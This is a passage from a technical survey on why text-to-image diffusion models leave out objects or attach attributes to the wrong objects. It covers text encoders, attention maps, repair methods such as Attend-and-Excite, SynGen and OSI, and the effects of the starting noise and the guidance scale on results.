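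The second signal is attention in CLIP's first layer, which should show how strongly the encoder connects a colour to its object. Hiding the attribute from other words in that layer raised the attribute's loss rate by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point in a middle layer. In one of the CLIP encoders, the attention score separated correct colour–object pairs from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 (guessing gives 0.5). But a colour is usually right next to its object, and the AUROC fell to about 0.65 after the researchers controlled for distance, so the score mostly measures which words are close together.

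TIE strengthens the vectors of high-entropy words, pulls each attribute and its object together, and pushes unrelated pairs apart. The table shows T2I-CompBench scores, multiplied by 100, before and after applying TIE.

| Category | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59.4 → 70.0 | 78.4 → 79.4 | 77.7 → 78.3 |
| Shape | 50.7 → 56.3 | 59.3 → 61.2 | 61.2 → 61.9 |
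| Texture | 59.6 → 67.0 | 74.6 → 76.0 | 75.2 → 75.5 |
| Spatial relations | 62.5 → 63.2 | 66.1 → 65.9 | 68.4 → 69.3 |
| Complex prompts | 44.4 → 45.8 | 49.7 → 49.9 | 50.5 → 51.5 |

TIE greatly improves attributes on Stable Diffusion XL and adds about two seconds per image, but its gains on the 3.5 models are all under two points. TIE changes only the CLIP vectors, and the 3.5 models also read the prompt through T5, so faults in CLIP probably affect them less. The scores come from an automatic judge and do not separate missing objects from wrong attributes.

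### Larger encoders

Developers have mostly dealt with CLIP's weaknesses by adding another encoder or replacing CLIP with one. Google's Imagen used T5, which was trained only on text, and its developers found that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the denoiser. ELLA, one of several systems that *GRAN-TED* (2025) describes, connects a large language model to the image generator. These systems also differ in their training data and denoisers, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

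In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared 12 text encoders and held everything else fixed. They trained 27 image models, based on the design of Stable Diffusion 2, on the same 46 million image–caption pairs. They scored the images on GenAI-Bench using VQAScore with GPT-4o as the judge. The encoders included Mistral-7B, a language model, and bge-Gemma2, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to represent the meaning of texts.

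| Skill | CLIP | T5-XXL | Mistral-7B, last layer | Mistral-7B, all layers | bge-Gemma2, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.665 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Telling similar objects apart | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
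| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

A language model's last layer specialises in predicting the next word, and its vectors did worse than T5's. Normalising the vectors from every layer and averaging them made Mistral-7B better than T5 on average. Given a prompt for a gorilla and a mechanical monkey, the image model drew a gorilla with robotic parts and no monkey when it used only the last layer, but drew both animals when it used all the layers. Mistral-7B also has a causal mask, which is further evidence that the mask itself does not prevent good results.

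CLIP's low scores are partly due to how it was tested. The CLIP model had 354 million parameters, while T5 had 4.7 billion. The test also used prompts that a language model had lengthened, so CLIP's 77-token limit probably cut some of them short.

CLIP can outperform other text encoders on shorter prompts. Chen, Qian and colleagues compared their CLIP without a causal mask, an in-house language model and T5-XXL in the same image model. On GenEval, CLIP scored 70.4, the language model 72.6 and T5 65.3. On T2I-CompBench, CLIP scored highest with 51.4, while the other two scored 48.6 and 48.0. T5 had the lowest validation loss of the three, so the close link that Esser and colleagues saw between this loss and prompt-following does not always hold when the encoder changes.

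The text encoder's size may also matter less than it seems. In *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a much smaller T5-Base learned most of T5-XXL's ability to guide an image model. Training worked much better when it took account of the image model's output than when T5-Base only copied the larger encoder's vectors.

T5 has weaknesses too. In the experiment with coloured shapes, Wang, Fan and Pan also trained a version with T5, which computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. It got the arrangement right 81% of the time for prompts like "red square is above blue circle". When they added "the" before "blue circle", that fell to 50%, while the version with random vectors and positions stayed at 86%. The T5 version had learned to get the arrangement mainly from the vector for the second shape, and the extra word shifted that vector. Masking "above"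 made little difference. These models were trained on only a narrow set of sentences, so adding "the" is unlikely to affect a large generator as much. The test still shows that an encoder can mix information in a way that makes the denoiser more sensitive to small changes in wording.

### The same encoder with more explicit text

A study from July 2026 changed the text and kept the encoder. Chen, Deng and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained the image model BAGEL on the same images with 15 styles of caption. Three were ordinary prose of different lengths. The others were structured captions with labelled fields for each object's attributes and often its position and relations to other objects. To measure how much a caption tells about its image *I*, they used a vision-language model to compute

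$$\text{GPG} = \sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the caption's *t*-th token and the sum covers only tokens with real content. The value is high if seeing the image makes the caption much easier to predict. The final training loss fell in almost a straight line as this measure rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Longer prose barely changed the loss, while extra fields lowered it. Each model had only one training run, and the line may differ for other image models.

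A matched comparison used two versions of Qwen-Image, trained on the same images for the same length of time, one with prose captions and the other with structured captions. A language model expanded the user's prompt into the format each version was trained on. On GenEval 2, the prose version scored 56.2 and the structured version 72.5, measured by Soft-TIFA's geometric mean. Both had the same architecture, so a stronger text encoder cannot explain the gap. The structured captions also contained more information, such as each object's coordinates, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the format alone.

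### How much the encoder explains

Swapping two animals or rotating a vector changes what the model leaves out, so the encoder is one cause of omission. The evidence that it is the main cause is weaker. Chen, Tseng and colleagues also tested SynGen, which steers the attention layers during generation without changing the encoder's output. With SynGen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both animals in 52% of images, compared with 14.5% without it. So in many of the failures, CLIP's vectors contained enough information to draw both animals, but the denoiser did not use it. Adding TEBOpt to SynGen raised the success rate by another 4.5 points.

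CLIP's particular faults cannot explain why FLUX.1-dev did badly on prompts with six objects, because that model reads its token vectors from T5, which has no causal mask. T5 may lose some of those objects too. But researchers have also found some of the same failures in models trained with no text encoder.

Of these failures, misbinding has decreased most clearly as encoders have improved. In FineGRAIN, the four newer models, which all include T5, were far better at colour binding than Stable Diffusion XL, which relies on two CLIP encoders. The newer models also had new denoisers and training data, but the gains from Magnet and TIE suggest that the encoder explains some of the improvement. Exact counts have improved much less. Even Qwen-Image, which encodes prompts with a large vision-language model, often drew the wrong number of objects in GenEval 2. Negation also remains difficult. Probes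 show that modern encoders do register the word "no", so at least some negation errors must arise after encoding.

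## How attention lets one object crowd out another

If CLIP's vectors often contain enough information to draw both a cat and a dog, Stable Diffusion 1.4 must lose one of the animals later. The attention layers are the obvious place to look, because the prompt reaches that model's denoiser only through them. Researchers can also inspect the attention maps these layers produce.

That record is the cross-attention map, which shows how strongly each region of the picture draws on a single word. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) averages the maps from all the layers and heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that divide the picture into 16 × 16 patches. The result is a table $A_t$, in which $A_t[i,j,n]$ is the share of patch $(i,j)$'s text input that comes from token $n$ at step $t$. The values for "cat" alone form a small picture that is bright where the patches draw mostly on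 "cat".

Each patch divides its attention among the words, so a strong word can crowd out a weak one. Suppose the starting noise happens to match "cat" slightly better than "dog" almost everywhere. Most patches then take in more of "cat", which makes them more catlike, and at the next step they match "cat" even better. After a few steps, there may be no region left for the dog. This feedback is an inference from how attention works, but it is consistent with the finding that when researchers force two objects' attention maps apart during the first half of generation and then stop, the maps stay apart.

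### What the failures look like in the maps

An object's attention map can be bright even when the object is missing from the picture. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew the cat from a prompt but not the frog. The map for "cat" matched the cat, while the map for "frog" was bright in places unrelated to a frog, so someone who looked only at that map might have concluded that the picture contained a frog.

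When objects blend, their attention maps cover the same place. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, found this overlap in Stable Diffusion 3 for "a duck and a goose" as early as the fifth of 28 steps. In misbinding, an adjective's map overlaps the wrong noun's map. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, traced the maps for "a red crown and a golden strawberry" and found that the maps for all four words started out intertwined. Some of this overlap may occur because the text vector for a later word carries traces of the earlier ones.

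The choice of layer also matters. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) compared attention maps from all 57 blocks of FLUX.1-dev with the true outline of the main object in 100 images. The best match came from the last of the 19 blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. Wei and colleagues report that the first four blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 barely distinguish one object from another. A map from the wrong block could therefore make an object seem neglected even if the model goes on to draw it well.

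### Attend-and-Excite

Chefer and colleagues reasoned that every object needs at least one patch that reads strongly from its word. Their method, Attend-and-Excite, checks this during generation and adjusts the noisy latent when a word falls short. It doesn't retrain anything. At each of the first 25 of 50 steps, it does the following:

1. It runs the denoiser once and collects the map for each object word. It leaves out the marker at the start of the prompt, which always receives a lot of attention, and rescales the other tokens' shares.
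2. It blurs each map slightly, so that a single bright patch is not enough.
3. It finds the highest value in each map and computes the loss from the most neglected word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\Big(1 - \max_{i,j} A_t^{s}[i,j]\Big).$$

4. It moves the latent a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}.$$

5. It runs the denoiser again on the adjusted latent and continues to the next step.

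If the highest value is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog", the two words have losses of 0.3 and 0.8. The method uses only the larger loss, so this update targets only "frog". At steps 0, 10 and 20, every object word must also reach a minimum value of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. If one doesn't, the method repeats the update up to 20 times.

Chefer and colleagues tested Attend-and-Excite on prompts built from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours. They used 66 prompts with two animals, 144 with an animal and a coloured object, and 66 with two coloured objects. They generated 64 images for each prompt, using the same 64 seeds for every method. Another model then captioned the images, and they used CLIP to compare the captions with the prompts. The average similarity rose from 0.767 with plain Stable Diffusion to 0.806 with Attend-and-Excite for two animals, from 0.793 to 0.830 for an animal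 and an object, and from 0.765 to 0.811 for two objects. In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite received 77% to 91% of the votes against plain Stable Diffusion and two other methods.

Neither result shows how many images were correct. Chang and colleagues later measured this with human judges when they used Attend-and-Excite as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

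| Prompts | SD 1.4 | SD 1.4 with Attend-and-Excite | SD 2.1 | SD 2.1 with Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, from Chefer and colleagues' templates | 61.4 | 83.6 | 72.4 | 85.4 |
| Two objects, from COCO classes | 45.6 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 69.4 |
| Three objects, from COCO classes | 12.4 | 29.0 | 14.0 | 34.3 |

The gains are large, but about two-thirds of the three-object images were still wrong even with the better model.

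The extra work increased the time per image on an A100 graphics processor from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or to 15.4 when the method had to repeat its updates. The adjustments can also make the latent unlike those the denoiser was trained on. Chefer and colleagues saw artifacts when they continued the updates through all 50 steps, and unusual combinations such as an elephant with a sombrero sometimes looked like paintings. The object that the model had drawn best also became slightly less recognisable, with its CLIP similarity falling by 2% to 3%.

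### Keeping adjectives with their nouns

Attend-and-Excite makes sure that the sphere gets some attention, but nothing in its loss says that the sphere should be blue. Rassin and colleagues' method, SynGen, adds that through grammar. A parser finds each noun and the words that modify it. SynGen then pulls the map of each modifier towards the map of its noun and pushes both away from the other words in the prompt. For a modifier *m*, its noun *n* and the set *U* of unrelated words, the loss is

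$$\mathrm{dist}(A_m, A_n) - \frac{1}{2|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big[\mathrm{dist}(A_m, A_u) + \mathrm{dist}(A_u, A_n)\big],$$

added up over all such pairs. Each map is first rescaled to sum to 1. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over both directions. As in Attend-and-Excite, the latent takes a step down the gradient at each of the first 25 of 50 steps.

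Human raters counted the errors on three sets of prompts. The table gives percentages of attributes or objects, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model.

| Prompts | Measure | SD 1.4 | Attend-and-Excite | SynGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' templates | Attributes on the right object | 59.1 | 81.9 | 94.8 |
| | Attributes on a wrong object | 68.6 | 63.8 | 23.8 |
| | Missing objects | 20.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
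| Unusual modifiers, up to three per object | Attributes on the right object | 47.8 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| | Attributes on a wrong object | 30.4 | 31.6 | 19.5 |
| | Missing objects | 26.2 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| Photo captions, some with swapped colours | Attributes on the right object | 52.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| | Attributes on a wrong object | 27.2 | 26.4 | 14.4 |
| | Missing objects | 36.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

An attribute can count as both right and wrong, for example when the cube and the sphere both come out red. SynGen is clearly better at binding, and Attend-and-Excite is slightly better at including objects, which is what each loss was designed for. On captions that people had written for photographs, shown in the last row, neither method reduced omissions by more than about three percentage points. Much of the success on prompts like "a frog and a pink bench" may not carry over to ordinary descriptions.

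Rassin and colleagues also tried each half of the loss alone. When they used only the half that pulls an adjective and its noun together, more objects went missing, including a crown, a cat and a tomato. Using only the half that pushes unrelated words apart separated objects less cleanly, and a cat merged with a pillow. Pushing unrelated words apart therefore seems to help prevent missing objects as well as wrong colours.

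SynGen took 9.8 seconds per image, compared with 8.8 for Attend-and-Excite and 4 for plain Stable Diffusion on the same computer. Its effect on how the images look is less clear. Raters in the main comparison found SynGen's images the most attractive on all three sets of prompts. But in a comparison of versions of the loss on 100 prompts, raters preferred the look of plain Stable Diffusion's images in 28% of cases and that of the full method's in 22%. Intervening in all 50 steps made blurred images more common.

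### Similar objects in Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 made many of these repairs unnecessary for easy pairs such as a frog and a bench. Wei and colleagues found that it still had trouble with similar objects, with success rates below 20% in the worst cases. They traced this to three places in the joint attention.

Some confusion came from the order of the blocks. For a bear and a panda, blocks 5 to 8 had no separate regions for the two animals and mixed their features into the latent. Blocks 9 to 12 did have separate regions, but the features were already mixed, and the picture showed two pandas. In other images, the CLIP and T5 vectors for the same word pointed to different parts of the image. Sometimes the vectors pointed to the same part, but the two animals were so alike that both were matched to the same region.

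The repair uses a separate loss for each problem. One makes the maps from the earlier blocks match those from the later ones, another brings the CLIP and T5 maps together, and a third penalises overlap between objects. At step 5, the system measures how much of each object's region overlaps with the others. If any object exceeds 20%, the system starts again and keeps the object with the most overlap out of the shared area. If that fails too, it rejects the seed. Wei and colleagues report much higher success rates than earlier methods. The early check is useful on its own because it can stop a bad image after about a sixth of the work.

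### Words against thousands of image tokens

In joint attention, words also compete with image tokens for attention. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that this competition weakens the prompt's influence, because image tokens outnumber text tokens eight to one when FLUX.1-dev makes a 1024 × 1024-pixel image.

The invented patch from earlier scores 2 against "cube", 1 against "sphere" and 0 against nine other words. With cross-attention, "cube" gets 39% of the weight. If the same softmax also includes 4,096 image tokens that score 0, that share falls to 0.18%.

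This argument is weaker than it looks. FLUX was trained with all those image tokens present, so training could have raised the scores for words to compensate. Lv and colleagues measured much less attention to text in joint attention than in cross-attention, but in cross-attention all the attention goes to text by design. Their experiment giving the text more weight provides better evidence.

Their method, TACA, multiplies every score between an image token and a text token by a factor $\gamma$ before the softmax:

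$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in \text{text}} e^{\gamma s_{ik}} + \sum_{k \in \text{image}} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

They set $\gamma$ to 1.2 for the first three of 30 steps, when the layout takes shape, and to 1 after that. In the invented example, the share for "cube" rises from 0.18% to 0.27% and the share for "sphere" from 0.07% to 0.08%. So the formula most helps the word that already has the larger share. That is useful if "sphere" has the larger share in some other patch, but the formula may do little for a word that doesn't lead in any patch.

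TACA alone produced artifacts such as a bowl floating in the air, so Lv and colleagues added a small set of weights and fine-tuned them on 10,000 captioned images. On T2I-CompBench, the score of FLUX.1-dev rose from 76.8 to 78.4 for colour, from 50.6 to 53.6 for shape and from 67.6 to 68.7 for texture. Fine-tuning without the change to attention gave almost no improvement on a smaller sample, so the gains probably come from that change. Fifty people compared images for 25 prompts and favoured TACA for matching the text in 82% of their choices. Automatic scores for image quality did not fall.

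PLADIS takes a different approach and makes attention more selective. Kim and Sim (2025), in *PLADIS*, replace the softmax with a function called entmax, which can give low-scoring words a weight of exactly zero. They then exaggerate the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{At} + \lambda\,(\mathrm{At}_{\text{sparse}} - \mathrm{At}), \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

For the invented patch in a cross-attention layer, the softmax weights are 39% for "cube", 14% for "sphere" and 5% for each of the other words. Entmax at Kim and Sim's default setting gives 83%, 17% and 0%. PLADIS gives 127%, 20% and −5%, so it subtracts the contribution of the other words. A word that scores poorly in every patch would be subtracted in all of them, so it isn't obvious that PLADIS should restore a missing object.

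Kim and Sim developed PLADIS on Stable Diffusion XL, where it raised the average CLIPScore on COCO captions from 25.9 to 26.6 and added 0.56 seconds to a 2.5-second generation. Higher values of $\lambda$ smoothed out textures and could cause artifacts. Kim and Sim had not yet tried PLADIS on models with joint attention, and CLIPScore doesn't measure how many objects are missing. The study described next tested it on such models and counted missing objects.

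### A signal that an object is missing

Text vectors in joint attention change as the picture develops. In May 2026, Baek and colleagues measured how well these vectors reveal a missing object. For each attention head in FLUX.1-dev, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. Each probe received the key vector of an object word during generation and predicted whether the object would be in the final image.

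The data came from prompts with two objects, such as "a photo of a car and a book". An example was kept only if a detector and a question-answering model agreed on whether the object was present. Each kind of object was present in half of its examples and absent in the other half, so a probe could not score well just by learning which kinds are often missing. This left 822 examples.

Probes on the early layers did little better than guessing, presumably because the text tokens did not yet contain much information from the image. In the middle layers, the best head reached 91.0%, and the top 300 of the 1,368 heads all exceeded 80%. The 91.0% is probably slightly too high, since it is the best of 1,368 results on a validation set of only 168 examples, but chance cannot explain 300 heads above 80%.

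Accuracy peaked at the intermediate steps, where 97% of the previews agreed with the final image about whether the object was there. Only 41% agreed in the earliest steps, when nearly every object is still absent, including those that will appear in the final image. For the car and the book, the probes' predicted probability of each object began to rise at the step when the object became visible in the preview.

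Baek and colleagues then used this signal to change the picture. For each head, they took the average key for missing objects and subtracted the average key for present ones:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{missing}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{present}], \qquad \theta = \delta / \lVert\delta\rVert.$$

During generation they shift the key of each object word in that direction,

$$k_c \leftarrow k_c + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

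where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the keys along $\theta$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength (5 for FLUX.1-dev). They do this in the top 300 heads for the first 15 of 30 steps, and call the method Omission Signal Intervention, or OSI.

OSI makes the key for "sphere" more like the key of a missing object, which may seem backwards. A plausible explanation is that the denoiser has learned to draw the object when it receives such a key, and that the signal fades once the object appears. OSI keeps the signal strong for longer.

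The next table gives the accuracy on prompts with two to six objects, with all methods on the same prompts.

| Model and method | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| with TACA | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| with PLADIS | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| with OSI | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
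| with TACA | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| with OSI | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

On FLUX.1-dev, TACA and PLADIS help with two to four objects but hardly at all with five or six. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TACA helps with five objects but does worse than the unmodified model with four. Both methods change attention to the whole prompt, while OSI acts specifically on the object words, which may be why it does better with six objects. FLUX.1-dev with OSI still fails on six objects more often than it succeeds. If the objects appeared independently, six-object accuracies of 0.18 and 0.40 would mean that each object appears 75% and 86% of the time, respectively.

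OSI also improved attribute scores when Baek and colleagues shifted the keys of the adjectives along with those of the nouns, even though they had trained the probes only on objects. On T2I-CompBench, FLUX.1-dev rose from 50.0 to 58.2 for shape and from 64.2 to 70.4 for texture, but only from 79.2 to 80.1 for colour. Shifting the nouns alone lowered the colour score to 76.8. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gains were smaller, at three points for shape and about two for texture, and TACA beat OSI on colour. Probes on that model were less accurate, and its T5 tokens carried a clear signal while its CLIP tokens carried almost none.

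The main side effect of OSI is that the model sometimes drew extra copies of an object when the prompt specified only one. This could be a real drawback, since wrong counts are now among the most common errors of the best products. Two automatic measures of image quality rose slightly for FLUX.1-dev on GenEval prompts and fell slightly for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Adding a fixed vector should take almost no extra time, unlike the repeated gradient steps of Attend-and-Excite, but someone has to collect the examples and train the probes for each new model.

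### Does weak attention cause omission?

A missing object and a weak attention map could both result from something else, such as unlucky starting noise. Chang and colleagues tried to repair failed prompts by adding a description to the missing object, for instance by changing "donut" to "hollow-centered donut". The objects' attention scores became more equal in 80.9% of the images this fixed, but in only 29.0% of the images it failed to fix. The association is strong, but the added words could have made the object easier to draw and evened out the attention as a by-product.

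The success of Attend-and-Excite also doesn't settle whether low attention causes an object to be left out. The method changes the latent, not the attention weights, and uses attention only to choose the direction of the change. If a latent that produces high attention to "frog" usually already contains the beginnings of a frog, the method would work even if attention only indicated the frog and didn't cause it to appear.

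Chefer and colleagues tested a more direct change using Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that multiplies a word's existing attention weights by up to two. It often failed to bring back a missing object, and Attend-and-Excite beat it by at least 5% on the CLIP similarity of the most neglected object. They explain that a missing object has no region of its own, so strengthening attention in the same places doesn't help. Low total attention is therefore probably only part of the problem, since the word also needs its own region of the image.

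High attention in one place isn't enough to make an object appear either. When Chefer and colleagues left out the blurring step, the word "crown" reached a very high attention value on a tiny area of a rabbit's head, and no full crown appeared. *CoCoNO* (2024) reports that some objects still went missing or blended under a method that adjusts the starting noise until every object has a strong attention map that overlaps with no other. *CoCoNO* attributes this to self-attention, in which image regions exchange information, and requires each object to have its own segment in the self-attention maps as well.

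Some heavily attended tokens are dispensable. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the token that received the most attention in each head of Stable Diffusion 3 at each step. In the middle layer they tested, this token had received an average of 9.5% of all attention. Across 553 GenEval prompts, blocking it changed the CLIP similarity between image and prompt by only 0.0005, although the pictures changed about six times as much as when the researchers blocked random tokens. A bright attention map therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the word. But Wu and Summa did not identify which words or markers they blocked, and CLIP similarity is a poor measure of whether an object is missing, so the result is weak evidence about what blocking "sphere" would do.

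Blocking an object word does harm the image if it is blocked in the right attention head. In their small models that draw two coloured shapes, Wang and colleagues found one head in which the patches that would become the square attended to "square" and those that would become the circle attended to "circle". Cutting off that head's access to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, while doing the same to other heads made almost no difference. Most attention maps show an average over all heads, which could easily hide such a head.

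The strongest evidence that attention can cause omission in a full-sized model comes from OSI, which shifts a word's keys. A head uses its keys only to compute attention weights, so shifting a key can affect the picture only by changing which tokens attend to that word, and how strongly. Baek and colleagues took 100 images in which FLUX.1-dev had left out an object and generated them again with OSI applied to one missing object's word. The object appeared in 70% of the new images. When they applied OSI to the words for objects that were already there, the missing object appeared in only 14%. Reversing the direction of the shift made omission worse, with accuracy falling from 0.81 to 0.72 for two objects and from 0.18 to 0.02 for six.

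However, part of the gain does not depend on the direction of the shift. Shifting the same keys in a random direction raised the accuracy for six objects from 0.18 to 0.30, more than half of OSI's improvement. For two objects, a random shift gave only 0.84, compared with 0.92 for OSI. On long lists, almost any disturbance to the object words seems to bring back some of the crowded-out objects, perhaps because it breaks up an early layout in which a few objects have already taken all the space.

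## Starting noise and the sampling process

If even a random shift of the object words can bring back a missing object, chance must play a large part in what goes missing. Much of that chance comes from the seed, which sets the starting noise. With the usual deterministic samplers, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture, so the noise determines anything the prompt leaves open, such as where the cube stands. A perfect model would produce a correct picture from any starting noise, but real models succeed far more often with some than with others.

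### Success rates by seed

*TIAM* (Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 552 prompts, one for each ordered pair of 24 everyday objects. The researchers used the same 64 seeds for every prompt, and an object detector checked whether both objects appeared. They tested six systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, each with and without Attend-and-Excite, and two models of other designs. All six drew single objects at least 95% of the time, but on average they drew both objects in a pair 41% to 65% of the time, depending on the system.

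Grimal and colleagues then calculated each seed's success rate over all 552 prompts. The rates varied more than luck would explain, since luck alone would keep most of them within about four percentage points of the model's average. The rates also varied more within each model than the averages did between models, so a benchmark that used a single seed for all its prompts could rank models wrongly. Grimal and colleagues recommend 32 images per prompt for a stable score. They also found that good seeds are specific to each model.

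Li, Le and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on counting in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four of the same object in various settings and generated 480 images from each of five seeds. A vision-language model judged 41.0% of the images from the best seed correct, compared with 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3% for the others. Chance could explain the differences among the last four, so the result depends mainly on one good seed. On 120 images of new kinds of object, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

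### How the noise sets the layout

Some seeds seem to work better than others because of where they place objects in the image. In one example from Li and colleagues, a seed tended to place two objects side by side with plenty of room, and 14 of its 16 images were correct. Another seed squeezed the objects into small areas, and only three of its images were correct.

In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that objects tend to appear in certain small regions of the starting noise, which they call trigger patches. When they copied a patch into different starting noise, an object appeared at the new location. They also trained a detector to find the patches before generation began.

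The coarse pattern of the starting noise matters most to a picture's layout. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 12 to 30 objects and compared small greyscale versions of the pictures. Pictures from different seeds had a correlation of only 0.10. When they kept the noise's coarse structure and redrew everything finer than an eighth of the image, the correlation was 0.74, even though this replaced 98% of the noise's variance.

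Theory suggests why so little noise has so much influence. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so the best possible prediction is a blurred average of all images that fit the prompt. At the next step the latent is a mixture of this blur and the original noise, which the denoiser treats as a real picture under heavy noise. A region that happens to look slightly like a sphere then becomes a likely place for one, and each later step strengthens the guess.

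The prompt has to influence these guesses before they become fixed. *Directed Diffusion* (2023) reported that early steps establish an object's position and shape, while later ones add detail. Yue and Vance tested the timing by replacing the number word for only five or six steps at a time. In all three models they tested this way, replacements with small numbers changed the count in the intended direction only during the earliest steps. *Make It Count* (2024) found that a program could count the objects partway through generation. If the layout has no place for the sphere by then, the remaining steps will mostly refine a picture without one.

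*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) concluded that noise influences the number of objects more than the prompt does. Yue and Vance found that in large crowds the count also depends on the fine part of the noise, so the same layout can hold different numbers of objects.

### Choosing or improving the noise

The simplest remedy is to use only good seeds. Li and colleagues tested 100 seeds on prompts for two to six objects, generating 30,000 images, and then used only the best three seeds for each number. Counting accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3% to 40.3% for PixArt-α, another open model. For Stable Diffusion, almost all of the gain came from prompts for three and four objects. Generation takes no longer, but the pictures vary less. Recall, an estimate of how much of the usual range of pictures the model still covers, fell from 76.7%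 to 73.9%.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pictures it had generated from the best seeds, so that random seeds would be usable again. This raised accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 41.8% when the training pictures came from random seeds. After they corrected the captions to match the pictures, accuracy was 51.3% with the best seeds and 49.2% with random ones, so the best seeds added only 2.1 percentage points once the captions were accurate.

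Other methods start from any noise and change it. *InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs the first denoising step and uses attention losses to check that each object has its own region of strong attention. If not, it adjusts the noise up to 50 times, then tries a new seed, for up to five rounds. A penalty keeps the noise close to the standard Gaussian distribution, because the model distorts pictures that start from anything else. Twelve volunteers compared InitNO with six alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it received 63% of their votes. The time per image rose from 8.3 to 18.9 seconds. The benefit was much smaller in later tests on Stable Diffusion XL, described below.

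Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, judge the finished picture instead of the attention maps. Their method needs a model that generates an image *G*(*ε*, *p*) from noise *ε* and prompt *p* in one step, so that it can easily calculate how a change in the noise would affect the result. It repeats the following update 50 times:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,p),\,p\big)\Big].$$

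The $R_i$ are four reward models, networks that score how well a picture matches its prompt or how much people would like it. *K* keeps the noise typical of a Gaussian, $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of each reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The method returns the highest-scoring picture from any step.

ReNO raised the GenEval score of SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.49 to 0.62. Its score on prompts with two objects rose from 0.51 to 0.82, so the unmodified model could draw many of the missing objects if it started from better noise. FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model related to FLUX.1-dev, rose from 0.64 to 0.72 overall but only from 0.18 to 0.21 on object position. Eyring and colleagues suspect the reward models are poor at judging how objects fit together. ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image and needs 15 to 50 gigabytes of graphics memory.

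### What stronger guidance buys

Users more often change the guidance scale than the noise. In the notation used earlier, where the guidance scale is 1 + *w*, guidance aims for the distribution

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x \mid c)\; p(c \mid x)^w.$$

The first factor is the distribution of pictures the model would generate from prompt *c* without extra guidance. The second is the model's estimate of how well a picture *x* fits the prompt.

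Suppose that without extra guidance, 40% of pictures contain both the cube and the sphere and 60% contain only the cube. If the model scores the complete pictures as fitting the prompt twice as well, then at *w* = 3 they get 2³ = 8 times the weight, and their share rises to 3.2/(3.2 + 0.6), or 84%. But if the model scores both kinds of picture equally, the share stays at 40% whatever the value of *w*.

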